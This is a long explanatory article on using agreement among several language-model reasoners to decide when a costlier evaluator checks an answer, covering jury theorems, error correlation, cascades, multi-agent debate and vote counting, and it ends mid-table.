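# Using agreement among language-model reasoners to decide when an evaluator checks the answer

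## How the scheme works

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. The scheme uses this variation to decide when an answer needs checking. Several model calls, known as *reasoners*, answer a question independently, and a program counts how many reach the same answer. If enough do, the program accepts that answer. Otherwise, it passes the question to an *evaluator*, which judges the candidate answers and can be another model, a piece of software such as a test suite, or a person. A good evaluator usually costs more or works more slowly than a reasoner, so the scheme limits how often it is used.

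### Two questions, start to finish

In this example, the program uses five reasoners and skips the evaluator if at least 80% of them agree. The first question concerns a 60-mile bicycle trip. The rider stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end; how far apart are the two stops? Four reasoners subtract both stretches and answer 25. The fifth forgets the final 15 miles and answers 40. The leading answer has a *vote share* of 80%, which just meets the threshold, so the program returns 25 without calling the evaluator.

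The second question is whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. Three reasoners answer yes and two answer no. The majority's share, 0.6, is below the threshold, so the program calls the evaluator. The evaluator looks up the population figures, finds that Albany, New York, is larger, and chooses "no", so the program returns the minority's answer.

The vote counts are illustrative, but both questions and both mistakes come from examples in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), by Wang, Wei and colleagues. Google's PaLM-540B model got each question wrong when it answered only once.

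### The loop and its five settings

```
settings:  N   number of reasoners
           T   agreement threshold (a vote share, e.g. 0.8)
           E   evaluator
           V   rule for using the evaluator's verdict
           R   round limit

feedback = none
for round = 1 to R:
    answers = N independent answers to the question (plus feedback, if any)
    leader  = most common answer
    share   = votes for leader / N
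    if share >= T:
        return leader               # accepted on agreement alone
    verdict = E(question, answers)
    result  = V(verdict, answers)
    if result is an answer:
        return result               # the leader, or a replacement
    feedback = verdict              # otherwise, try again
return fallback                     # round limit reached
```

The rule V has its own line because the evaluator's verdict does not determine what happens next. The rule may replace the leading answer whenever the evaluator rates another higher. A more cautious rule keeps the leading answer unless the evaluator finds a definite flaw in it, and a third option sends the reasoners back for another round with the evaluator's comments. The fallback on the last line might be the leading answer or a referral to a person.

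The *trigger rate* is the fraction of questions that the program sends to the evaluator, and it largely determines the scheme's cost. With five reasoners, a trigger rate of 30% and an evaluator that takes one call, a single round uses an average of 5.3 calls per question. If the evaluator is a person, the 0.3 evaluator checks per question add far more to the cost than the five reasoner calls.

### Plurality, majority, supermajority, unanimity

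"Enough of them agree" can mean several things. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) set three levels of agreement for groups of model agents that talk before deciding: more than 50%, more than 66%, and all of them. A fourth, weaker rule is that the answer with the most votes wins. With five voters, the four rules work out as follows.

| Rule | What the leading answer needs | Votes out of five | Weakest split that passes |
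|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | More votes than any other answer | 2 | 2–1–1–1 |
| Majority | More than half | 3 | 3–2 or 3–1–1 |
| Supermajority | More than 66% | 4 | 4–1 |
| Unanimity | Every vote | 5 | 5–0 |

Most papers call the plurality rule "majority voting", so an answer with two votes out of five can win a "majority vote" if the other three votes go to three different answers. The scheme here picks the leading answer by plurality, then uses the threshold to decide whether that answer has enough support to go through unchecked.

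In a small panel, different agreement thresholds can amount to the same rule. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) names four thresholds for panels of models that compare pairs of items: simple majority (0.5), qualified majority (0.75), near-consensus (0.9) and consensus (1.0). Five voters can only produce shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so near-consensus and consensus both require all five votes, and any threshold above 0.6 and up to 0.8 requires four.

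### Why agreement might signal correctness

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that different correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when errors are spread over many possible answers. Suppose two reasoners are each right 60% of the time, independently, and that a wrong reasoner picks evenly among 20 wrong answers. Both are right with probability 0.36, and they agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 20, or 0.008. So when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, the chance of a shared error rises to 0.16, and reasoners who agree are right only about 69% of the time.

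Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, the share of samples agreeing with the final answer correlates strongly with accuracy. They suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure, and the threshold in the loop above is based on that suggestion.

The classic mathematical argument is much older. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about juries choosing between two options, one of them correct. The modern statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it, rests on two assumptions:

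- **Competence.** Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half.
- **Independence.** Whether one voter is right has no statistical bearing on whether another is.

Given both, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. For three voters it equals p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where the first term is the probability that all three are right and the second is the probability that exactly two are, which can happen in three ways. If each voter is right 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8), this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so the majority's error rate is roughly half that of a single voter.

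Each assumption can fail, and then the gain is lost. If *p* is 0.4, the same formula gives a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time, less often than any one voter. This happens with language models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowers small models' accuracy on most hard science problems, because when a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra samples add votes to that answer. The requirement on each voter is slightly weaker when a question has many possible answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that with enough voters, the plurality answer is very likely to be right even when each voter is right less than half the time, provided the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one.

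Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Voters who share evidence or a way of looking at a problem make the same mistakes, even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume that a lack of communication makes voters independent. Reasoners share the wording of the question, much of their training text, and often the same model. In the extreme case, where three reasoners are right on exactly the same 80% of questions, the majority is right 80% of the time and the second and third votes add nothing. This overlap is called *error correlation*, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that switching on a model's reasoning mode increases it.

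### Where the evaluator's time goes

Condorcet's idealised voters also show why a split vote is the place to spend a check. Take five of them, each right 80% of the time on a two-option question, and accept any answer with at least four votes. The arithmetic comes out like this:

| Vote | Share of questions | Leading answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 or 4–1 | 74.4% | 0.9% |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 20% |

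A person will find about one error in 100 accepted answers and 20 in 100 answers chosen by a 3–2 split. On a 3–2 split, the leading answer is no more reliable than a single voter's, since the two opposing votes cancel two of its three. Taking the majority answer every time gives an error rate of 5.8% over all questions. A flawless evaluator that checks only the 3–2 splits would reduce it to 0.7%. Real reasoners share errors, so accepted answers will be wrong more often in practice, and the evaluator never sees those mistakes.

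The system in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) follows this logic closely. It draws four answers from a small model and stops there if all four match. If they differ, it makes one call to a stronger model, which examines the competing solutions without their vote counts. On three sets of maths and science problems, this beat plain voting by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points.

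The evaluator can be a person instead of a model. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) treats a failure to agree as a useful signal to bring in a stronger model, a human reviewer or more agents. Easy questions rarely need this escalation. On GSM8K, its three agents and a judge that scores their agreement finished 98% of questions in one round. They averaged about 4 calls per question and reached 97% accuracy, compared with 15 calls and 99% accuracy for a fixed five-round debate.

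### Where the parts came from

The voting half of the scheme dates from 2022. Researchers had already found that models solve more problems when they write out their intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency*, which samples many chains of thought from one model, ignores the differences in reasoning and returns the most common final answer. With 40 samples, PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with no extra training, and 5 or 10 samples gave most of the gain. Models have since become much better at solving such problems on the first try, and *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the benefit for newer models levels off early and sometimes reverses as samples are added.

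The idea of escalating comes from *cascades*, which try a cheap model first and call a more expensive one only when the cheap model's answer looks doubtful. Early cascades trained a separate small model to decide when an answer was doubtful. Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning*, instead checked whether several answers from the cheap model agreed, and came close to the expensive model's accuracy at 40% of its cost. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) examines how many models a cascade should contain.

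The repeated rounds draw mostly on *multi-agent debate*. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version in which several copies of a model answer separately, read one another's solutions and then revise their own. In a test on grade-school maths with three agents and two rounds, accuracy was 77% for a single agent, 81% for a vote and 85% for debate, though the margins of error on the last two figures overlap. Later work found less favourable results for debate. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven benchmarks. A single agent averaged 72.1%, the best debate arrangement 73.8%, and a plain vote on the first answers 76.9%.

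*Improving LLM Reasoning with Multi-Agent Tree-of-Thought Validator Agent* (Haji, Tabar and colleagues, 2024) combines reasoners, an evaluator and rounds in one system. Each reasoner runs a *tree-of-thoughts* search: it writes several possible next steps, a scoring prompt rates them, and the reasoner extends the best one. A validator then checks each finished chain for sound logic, correct facts and completeness, and marks it valid or invalid. The system counts only the answers from valid chains. If no answer wins a majority, a new round begins with the validator's feedback, up to a fixed number of rounds. Unlike the loop above, this system checks every chain before counting answers, so agreement avoids further rounds but doesn't reduce the checking in the current one.

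Haji and colleagues tested the system on 500 GSM8K questions (accuracy in %):

| Model | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | One tree search | Several, with validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.0 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.2 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.4 | 76.0 | 80.2 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 89.4 | 92.8 | 94.8 |

The average gain over a single tree search is about 5 points, nearly all of it from the two weaker models. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the validator, because the comparison doesn't include a plain vote among the same tree searchers, and voting alone might account for a good part of it. The system is also expensive to run. With GPT-4o-mini, one tree search used about 10,600 tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) per question, compared with 341 for a chain of thought, and the full system runs several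 searches plus the validator. On that model, the full system scored one point higher than a plain prompt, a difference of five questions out of 500.

Voting is the most common way to end a debate between models. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 papers from a literature search that ended in July 2025. Of the 97 systems that specify how they choose a final answer, 46.4% take the answer with the most votes and 20.6% continue until all agents agree, usually with a cap on rounds. The systems that most resemble the scheme described here are hybrids that seek agreement first and turn to a judge only when it fails. They make up 4.0% of the 151 systems in the survey, or about six. The survey includes only systems whose agents discuss the question with each other, so it leaves out designs like that of Agrawal and colleagues, in which the reasoners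 do not communicate.

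## Choosing the reasoners

Whoever builds the loop has to decide how many reasoners to run, how much they should differ, and whether they may read one another's answers before the program counts the votes. Correlation between the reasoners' errors matters to all three decisions, because a reasoner that repeats the others' mistakes increases the vote count without adding evidence that the answer is correct.

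### How many

A pollster who interviews five members of one household learns less than one who interviews five strangers, because people who live together tend to answer alike. Survey statisticians have corrected for this since the 1960s, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the same correction to language models. It gives the number of independent voters that *n* correlated ones are worth:

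```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

Here ρ is the error correlation. One can measure it by running the candidate reasoners on questions with known answers, scoring each answer 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and averaging the ordinary correlation coefficient over all pairs of reasoners. A ρ of 0 means that one reasoner's errors don't help predict another's, and a ρ of 1 means that the reasoners are always wrong on the same questions.

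The formula comes from the variance of the number of right answers. If each reasoner is right with probability *s*, then *n* independent reasoners give a variance of *n* × *s*(1 − *s*). Correlation adds ρ × *s*(1 − *s*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of reasoners. The total is the independent variance multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, so the fraction of right answers varies as much as it would with *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent reasoners.

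Seven reasoners with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75 independent voters. Extra reasoners soon stop helping:

| Reasoners | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 4.38 | 3.18 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 1.80 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 5 | 2 |

A group of reasoners can provide at most the equivalent of 1/ρ independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between reasoners. At a correlation of 0.5, going from three reasoners to seven more than doubles the cost and adds only a quarter of an independent vote. Even at 0.1, Bay and Yearick calculate that the tenth reasoner adds about 0.25 of an independent vote and the hundredth about 0.008.

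In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96. The full panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

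People often disagree about such sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were worth 1.99 votes on another task that had fixed right answers, choosing the better of two responses. Rewording the prompt or making the models' output more random barely changed the result, and asking for written reasoning lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94. Given these figures, there is little reason to use more than five reasoners.

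### What the effective number leaves out

The formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates, not the probability that the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that this probability depends on what the shared influences do. If they make some questions harder but leave every reasoner with a better-than-even chance of being right on each one, the majority converges on the truth as the panel grows, and correlation only slows it down. If they make the reasoners more likely to be wrong than right on some questions, the majority's error rate cannot fall below the share of such questions, however large the panel.

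Two hypothetical panels show how misleading this can be. Both answer two-option questions. Members of panel A are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 60% on the other half. Members of panel B are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 30% on the rest. Both panels have an average accuracy of 75% and an error correlation of 0.12, so the formula gives them the same rating.

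| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right, 7 reasoners | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| Majority right, unlimited reasoners | 100% | 90% |

The effective number is therefore useful for detecting a redundant panel, but it predicts the panel's accuracy poorly. An average over pairs also doesn't show how often all the reasoners fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that pairwise correlation understates that rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended questions.

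### Larger panels split more often

Adding reasoners also changes how often the evaluator has to step in. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked this out for Condorcet's ideal case of independent, equally accurate voters and two possible answers. They call a panel visibly split when each side has at least two votes. With *K* reasoners, each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance of a split is:

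```
1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)
```

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one reasoner is right, and the second is the chance that at most one is wrong. With 20 reasoners who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, but the panel splits on 61% of them. If each reasoner is right less than 80% of the time, adding reasoners eventually makes a split at least as likely as a correct majority. This happens at 14 reasoners if each is right 70% of the time, and at 6 if each is right 60% of the time.

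What this does to the trigger rate depends on how the program states its threshold. The same binomial arithmetic gives these rates:

| Reasoners | Unanimity required (*p* = 0.9) | At most one dissenter (*p* = 0.9) | 80% share required (*p* = 0.9) | 80% share required (*p* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 8% | 44% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 7% | 62% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% | 4% | 76% |

Under a unanimity rule, adding reasoners sends more questions to the evaluator, even though the majority answer becomes more reliable. If the threshold is instead a fixed share of the votes, the effect depends on the reasoners' accuracy, *p*, because the correct answer's vote share settles near *p* as the panel grows. The trigger rate falls towards zero on questions where *p* is above the threshold and rises towards 100% where it is below.

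Real panels usually split less often than the binomial prediction because their members make the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing a panel's actual split rate with that prediction. If the actual rate is still lower after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, that is evidence that the reasoners' errors are correlated.

Panel size also matters when a person sees the votes. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people generally made better decisions after consulting three AI advisers, whether or not the advisers agreed. With five advisers, near-even splits left people uncertain and undermined their decisions.

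### One model or several

The cheapest panel is one model sampled several times. When the question and settings are fixed, the samples are close to independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions with one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and found a run-to-run correlation of only 0.0007. Across many questions, the samples' results are still correlated because the same questions are hard for all of them.

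A vote among such samples is limited because extra samples only reinforce the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Bay and Yearick examined 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B on each of 500 competition maths problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. More samples cannot correct the vote on the remaining problems, but adding a second model might if its most common answers are different.

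Different models turn out to be less different than their names suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly and counted how often they chose the same wrong option:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
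| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

This measure differs from ρ, which records only whether two reasoners are wrong on the same question. It is arguably more important for this scheme, because a wrong answer can pass the threshold only if reasoners agree on it. Models from the same company or with the same architecture overlapped more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to assemble a panel that is both strong and varied.

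Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may buy so little. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both accept it is:

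```
p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))
```

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their error correlation is 0.36. They both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A builder choosing between a more accurate model and one from a different family should usually take the more accurate one.

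Giving copies of one model different personas, such as "mathematician" or "lawyer", is a simpler way to seek variety, but the results are mixed. When Choi and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, personas raised the accuracy of a vote on professional medicine questions from 79.4% to 82.4%. On grade-school maths, accuracy went from 94.0% to 93.7%.

### Switching models when the samples disagree

It is possible to keep most of the saving from a single model and bring in a second one only where it might help. Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, call their version ModelSwitch. It works as follows:

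1. Divide the sampling budget equally among the models, and order the models from strongest to weakest.
2. Draw the first model's share of the samples.
3. If all of them give the same answer, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise, move to the next model and repeat.
5. If no model before the last is unanimous, take a weighted vote over all the samples. Models with more consistent answers get more weight, as do models with better past performance.

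In the loop's terms, the agreement threshold is 100% and a second group of reasoners replaces the evaluator. With two models and an unweighted vote, stopping early doesn't change the result, because if the first model gives eight identical answers, the second model's eight samples can at best tie the vote, and a tie goes to the first model.

Chen and colleagues tested ModelSwitch with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models from 2024, and a budget of 16 samples per question. On MathBench, a set of maths problems, ModelSwitch scored 79.7%. Self-consistency with the same budget scored 75.3% using Gemini alone and 72.7% using GPT-4o mini alone. Across six benchmarks, ModelSwitch used 34% fewer samples than the budget allowed.

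The saving depends heavily on how hard the questions are. ModelSwitch averaged 9.2 samples per question on GSM8K and 13.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. It always takes eight samples from the first model and, when it calls the second, takes eight more, so it called the second model on about 15% of GSM8K questions and about two-thirds of MMLU-Pro questions.

A three-model version also outscored six systems whose models interact. With 15 samples each, it scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, while the six systems scored between 44.0% and 52.6%. None of the six beat the best single model, which scored 53% with one sample.

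### When a weaker model hurts

Adding weaker reasoners can lower the accuracy of a majority vote even when their errors are independent and each is right more often than not. For example, on two-option questions, one reasoner might be right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The majority is right if the strong reasoner is right and at least one of the others agrees (0.9 × 0.84), or if the strong reasoner is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36). The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong reasoner alone. The two weaker reasoners would each need to be right more than 75% of the time for the majority to beat the strong one.

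When there are more than two possible answers, it also matters which mistakes the weaker model makes. Chen and colleagues show that an equal mixture of samples from two models tends towards the right answer when the two models' combined probability for it is higher than for any wrong answer. In this invented example, both weak models are right 20% of the time:

| Answer | Strong model | Weak model, same mistake | Weak model, scattered mistakes |
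|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answer A | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong answer B | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Wrong answer C | 0% | 0% | 35% |

When the strong model is mixed with the first weak one, answer A gets a combined 100 points and the right answer gets 70, so the vote picks A. With the second weak model, the right answer still gets 70 points, but A gets only 50. Under the same condition, two models that each fail alone can succeed together if their most common wrong answers differ.

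Large panels of unequal models often do worse than their best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best one. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In Kohli's panel, removing a member improved accuracy in six cases out of nine.

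ModelSwitch avoids some of this damage by putting the strongest model first and giving weaker ones less weight. It beat self-consistency with the better model alone on MMLU-Pro, even though its two models were more than 10 points apart. A plain, equally weighted vote lacks this protection, so a model should join the panel only if adding it improves the vote on labelled questions. Identifying the best single model requires the same questions, and sometimes the results will show that no panel is worth running.

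### Answer first, discuss later

The threshold treats each matching answer as separate evidence. If a reasoner has read another's answer before giving its own, it may have simply copied that answer, and the vote share is then weak evidence of correctness. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports a similar pressure to conform. When small teams of models debated logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, majorities discouraged individual agents from correcting mistakes. The team's strength and diversity affected success most, while changing the order of discussion or showing the agents' confidence scores made little difference.

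Choi and colleagues explain mathematically why discussion might not help. In their model, each reasoner has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. It then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for each reasoner that gave it. Suppose five reasoners all start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the probability stays at 0.6.

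Choi and colleagues prove that a reasoner's belief in the right answer is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. The proof assumes that each reasoner's belief equals the average belief of the reasoners it reads, which holds at the start for copies of one model. It also assumes that reasoners only count answers, so the model leaves out what is supposed to make debate useful, which is that sound arguments persuade more than bad ones. It takes experiments to tell whether the theorem describes real debates.

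Even within the model, an unchanged average belief does not mean an unchanged vote. After one round, all five reasoners have updated on the same set of answers, so their next votes are correlated. Working through the example above gives:

| | Before discussion | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Each reasoner right | 60% | 60% |
| Majority right | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| At least four of five agree | 42.4% | 47.4% |
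| Accepted error rate at that threshold | 20.5% | 23.9% |

This hurts a scheme that skips the evaluator when reasoners agree, because more answers pass unchecked and more of those answers are wrong.

Choi and colleagues' experiments broadly fit this account. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round. On simple arithmetic, a vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B was right 99% of the time. When every agent read all the others' answers, accuracy was 76% with two rounds of debate and 67% with five. Over seven benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 72.4% with a vote and 69.9% with the best form of debate. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the best debates and the vote scored about the same on the two benchmarks tested. Debate did better in some tests, including the medicine questions with personas, where it scored 84.2% and the vote scored 82.4%.

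### Making debate help

Choi and colleagues also used the answer key to stop agents from changing a right answer, which raised average accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B above 82%. No real system has the answer key, so they tried the majority answer as a substitute. Agents either kept an answer that matched the majority or sometimes switched to the majority's answer. This raised the accuracy of two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, slightly below the 76.9% for a plain vote.

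Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, reply that ordinary debate lacks two things that help human groups:

- **Different starting answers.** Their system draws ten answers and picks five that include as many distinct answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%.
- **Calibrated confidence.** Each agent attaches a score from 0 to 10 to its answer. Calibrated scores are high when the agent is likely to be right and low when it isn't. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the agents to give such scores and to take account of one another's.

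With the second change, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round instead of staying level, if more confident answers are more often right and agents give them more weight. The theorem still assumes that the agents are copies of one model and all read one another's answers. Its new assumption that confidence tracks correctness is demanding, because untrained models often express high confidence in wrong answers.

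With both changes, debate beat a plain vote on all eight tests for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, by about 2.5 points on average. Choosing diverse starting answers without training beat the vote in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The full method requires training the agents and generates about 30 answers per question, compared with five for a simple vote, and Zhu and colleagues do not report a vote among the trained agents. Some of the gain may therefore come from the training or the extra computation. Still, the result shows that the martingale theorem limits only debate among agents that merely count answers.

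Choosing varied starting answers creates a problem for an agreement threshold. If eight of ten samples give the same answer and the program keeps five chosen for variety, that answer's share can fall from 80% to 60%. The lower share results from the selection and is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. A builder using this kind of debate should first count the original, independent answers, then start the debate only on questions where agreement is below the threshold.

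## Counting votes and setting the threshold

The numerator of a vote share depends on which answers the program treats as the same, and the denominator depends on how it handles replies it can't read. It makes sense to choose a threshold only after settling both.

### Deciding which answers match

Suppose five reasoners reply "1/2", "0.5", "one half", "2/4" and "0.4". A program that compares the raw text finds five different answers, each with 20% of the vote. The first four replies mean the same thing, so that answer's share should be 80%. The program must extract each final answer from the reasoning and convert it to a standard form before counting the votes.

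| Kind of answer | Same answer, different text | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,250 and 1250.0 | Drop separators, then read as a number |
| Formula | f(x) = 2 x and f(x)=2x | Remove spaces |
| Interval | (3, +∞) and (3, ∞) | Use one symbol for infinity |
| Multiple choice | "(B)" and the full text of option B | Replace with the letter |

The formula and interval examples come from *TinyV* (2025), which catalogues correct answers that automatic checkers reject. For maths, the procedure in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) is a reasonable one to follow. It uses Math-Verify, a program that reads mathematical notation, to parse the answer that follows the reasoning, then compares the result with the reference answer as text. If the texts differ, it runs Math-Verify's test for mathematical equivalence, which can still fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several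 answers.

A missed match splits the vote and sends an easy question to the evaluator, which wastes money. A false match is worse, because it can push a wrong answer over the threshold, but missed matches are much more common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such tools, reports that rule-based maths checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they recognise 35% to 58% of correct answers.

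Small miss rates add up across a panel. If five reasoners all give the same right answer and the program fails to detect each one 10% of the time, independently, it counts a unanimous vote only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With a threshold of four out of five, it accepts the answer 92% of the time. Misses tend to cluster on the same questions, so fewer votes would split than this suggests.

The review also describes a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. A numerical tolerance can cause this error, and it can also make the vote groups depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. This happens if 10,000 matches 10,001 and 10,001 matches 10,002, but 10,000 doesn't match 10,002. Rounding every answer to the same precision first avoids the grouping problem.

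Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to count, as long as the reasoners reply with a letter. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) used simple text rules to match 105 free-form answers to the options of science questions, but 33 were left unmatched. Asking the reasoners to put the letter on the last line is easier.

### Ties and unreadable replies

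If the threshold is above one half, no tied answer can reach it, so the program calls the evaluator and should show it all the tied answers. The program needs a tie-breaking rule only for the fallback at the round limit. Kaesberg and colleagues send tied agents back for another round of discussion and use the first agent's answer if the rounds run out.

Unreadable replies can distort the vote share. A reasoner may return nothing or run out of space before it reaches an answer. The program can then divide the votes for the leading answer by the number of readable answers or by the number of reasoners it called. If 30 reasoners produce three readable answers and all three are "B", the vote share is 100% by the first method and 10% by the second.

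This happens in practice. Gupta and colleagues drew 30 answers from Qwen3-14B, a small open model, for each of 100 graduate-level science questions. Of the 3,000 replies, 424 had no readable answer, and 358 of those were empty. The results for unanimous votes depended heavily on the denominator:

| Unanimity among | Questions accepted | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Readable answers | 41 | 38 (92.7%) |
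| Readable answers, at least five of them | 39 | 37 (94.9%) |
| All 30 replies | 21 | 19 (90.5%) |

Of the 41 "unanimous" questions, one had only three readable answers and another had only four, and the panel was wrong on one of these two. Counting every missing reply as a dissenting vote halved the number of accepted questions without making them more accurate, though there were too few questions to distinguish the accuracy figures. Requiring a minimum number of readable answers looks like the better rule for a panel of 30. For a panel of five, where a single missing reply is a fifth of the evidence, it is simpler and safer to divide the number of agreeing votes by five even when some replies are missing.

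### Agreement between longer texts

Two good summaries of an article rarely match word for word, so the program can't count identical answers. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, replace the vote share with a similarity score:

1. Several small models each write a response.
2. The program measures how similar each pair of responses is. Some measures count shared words, while others, such as BLEURT and SBERT, use a small language model to compare meanings.
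3. Each response gets the average of its similarities to the others.
4. The highest average is the agreement score. If it is high enough, the program returns that response. Otherwise, it calls a large model.

If responses A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.6, the average similarity to the other two responses is 0.70 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.55 for C. B has the highest average, so it is the candidate answer and the agreement score is 0.75. This score is an average similarity rather than a share of votes, so a threshold chosen for vote shares can't be reused here.

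In the experiment, ensembles of three small models (up to 8 billion parameters each) deferred to Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives each cascade's quality when it used 40% of the large model's computation, and the time it saved while staying within 2% of the large model's quality (0.5% for translation).

| Task (measure) | Cascade | Large model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, SQuAD (accuracy) | 84.3% | 82.7% | 60% |
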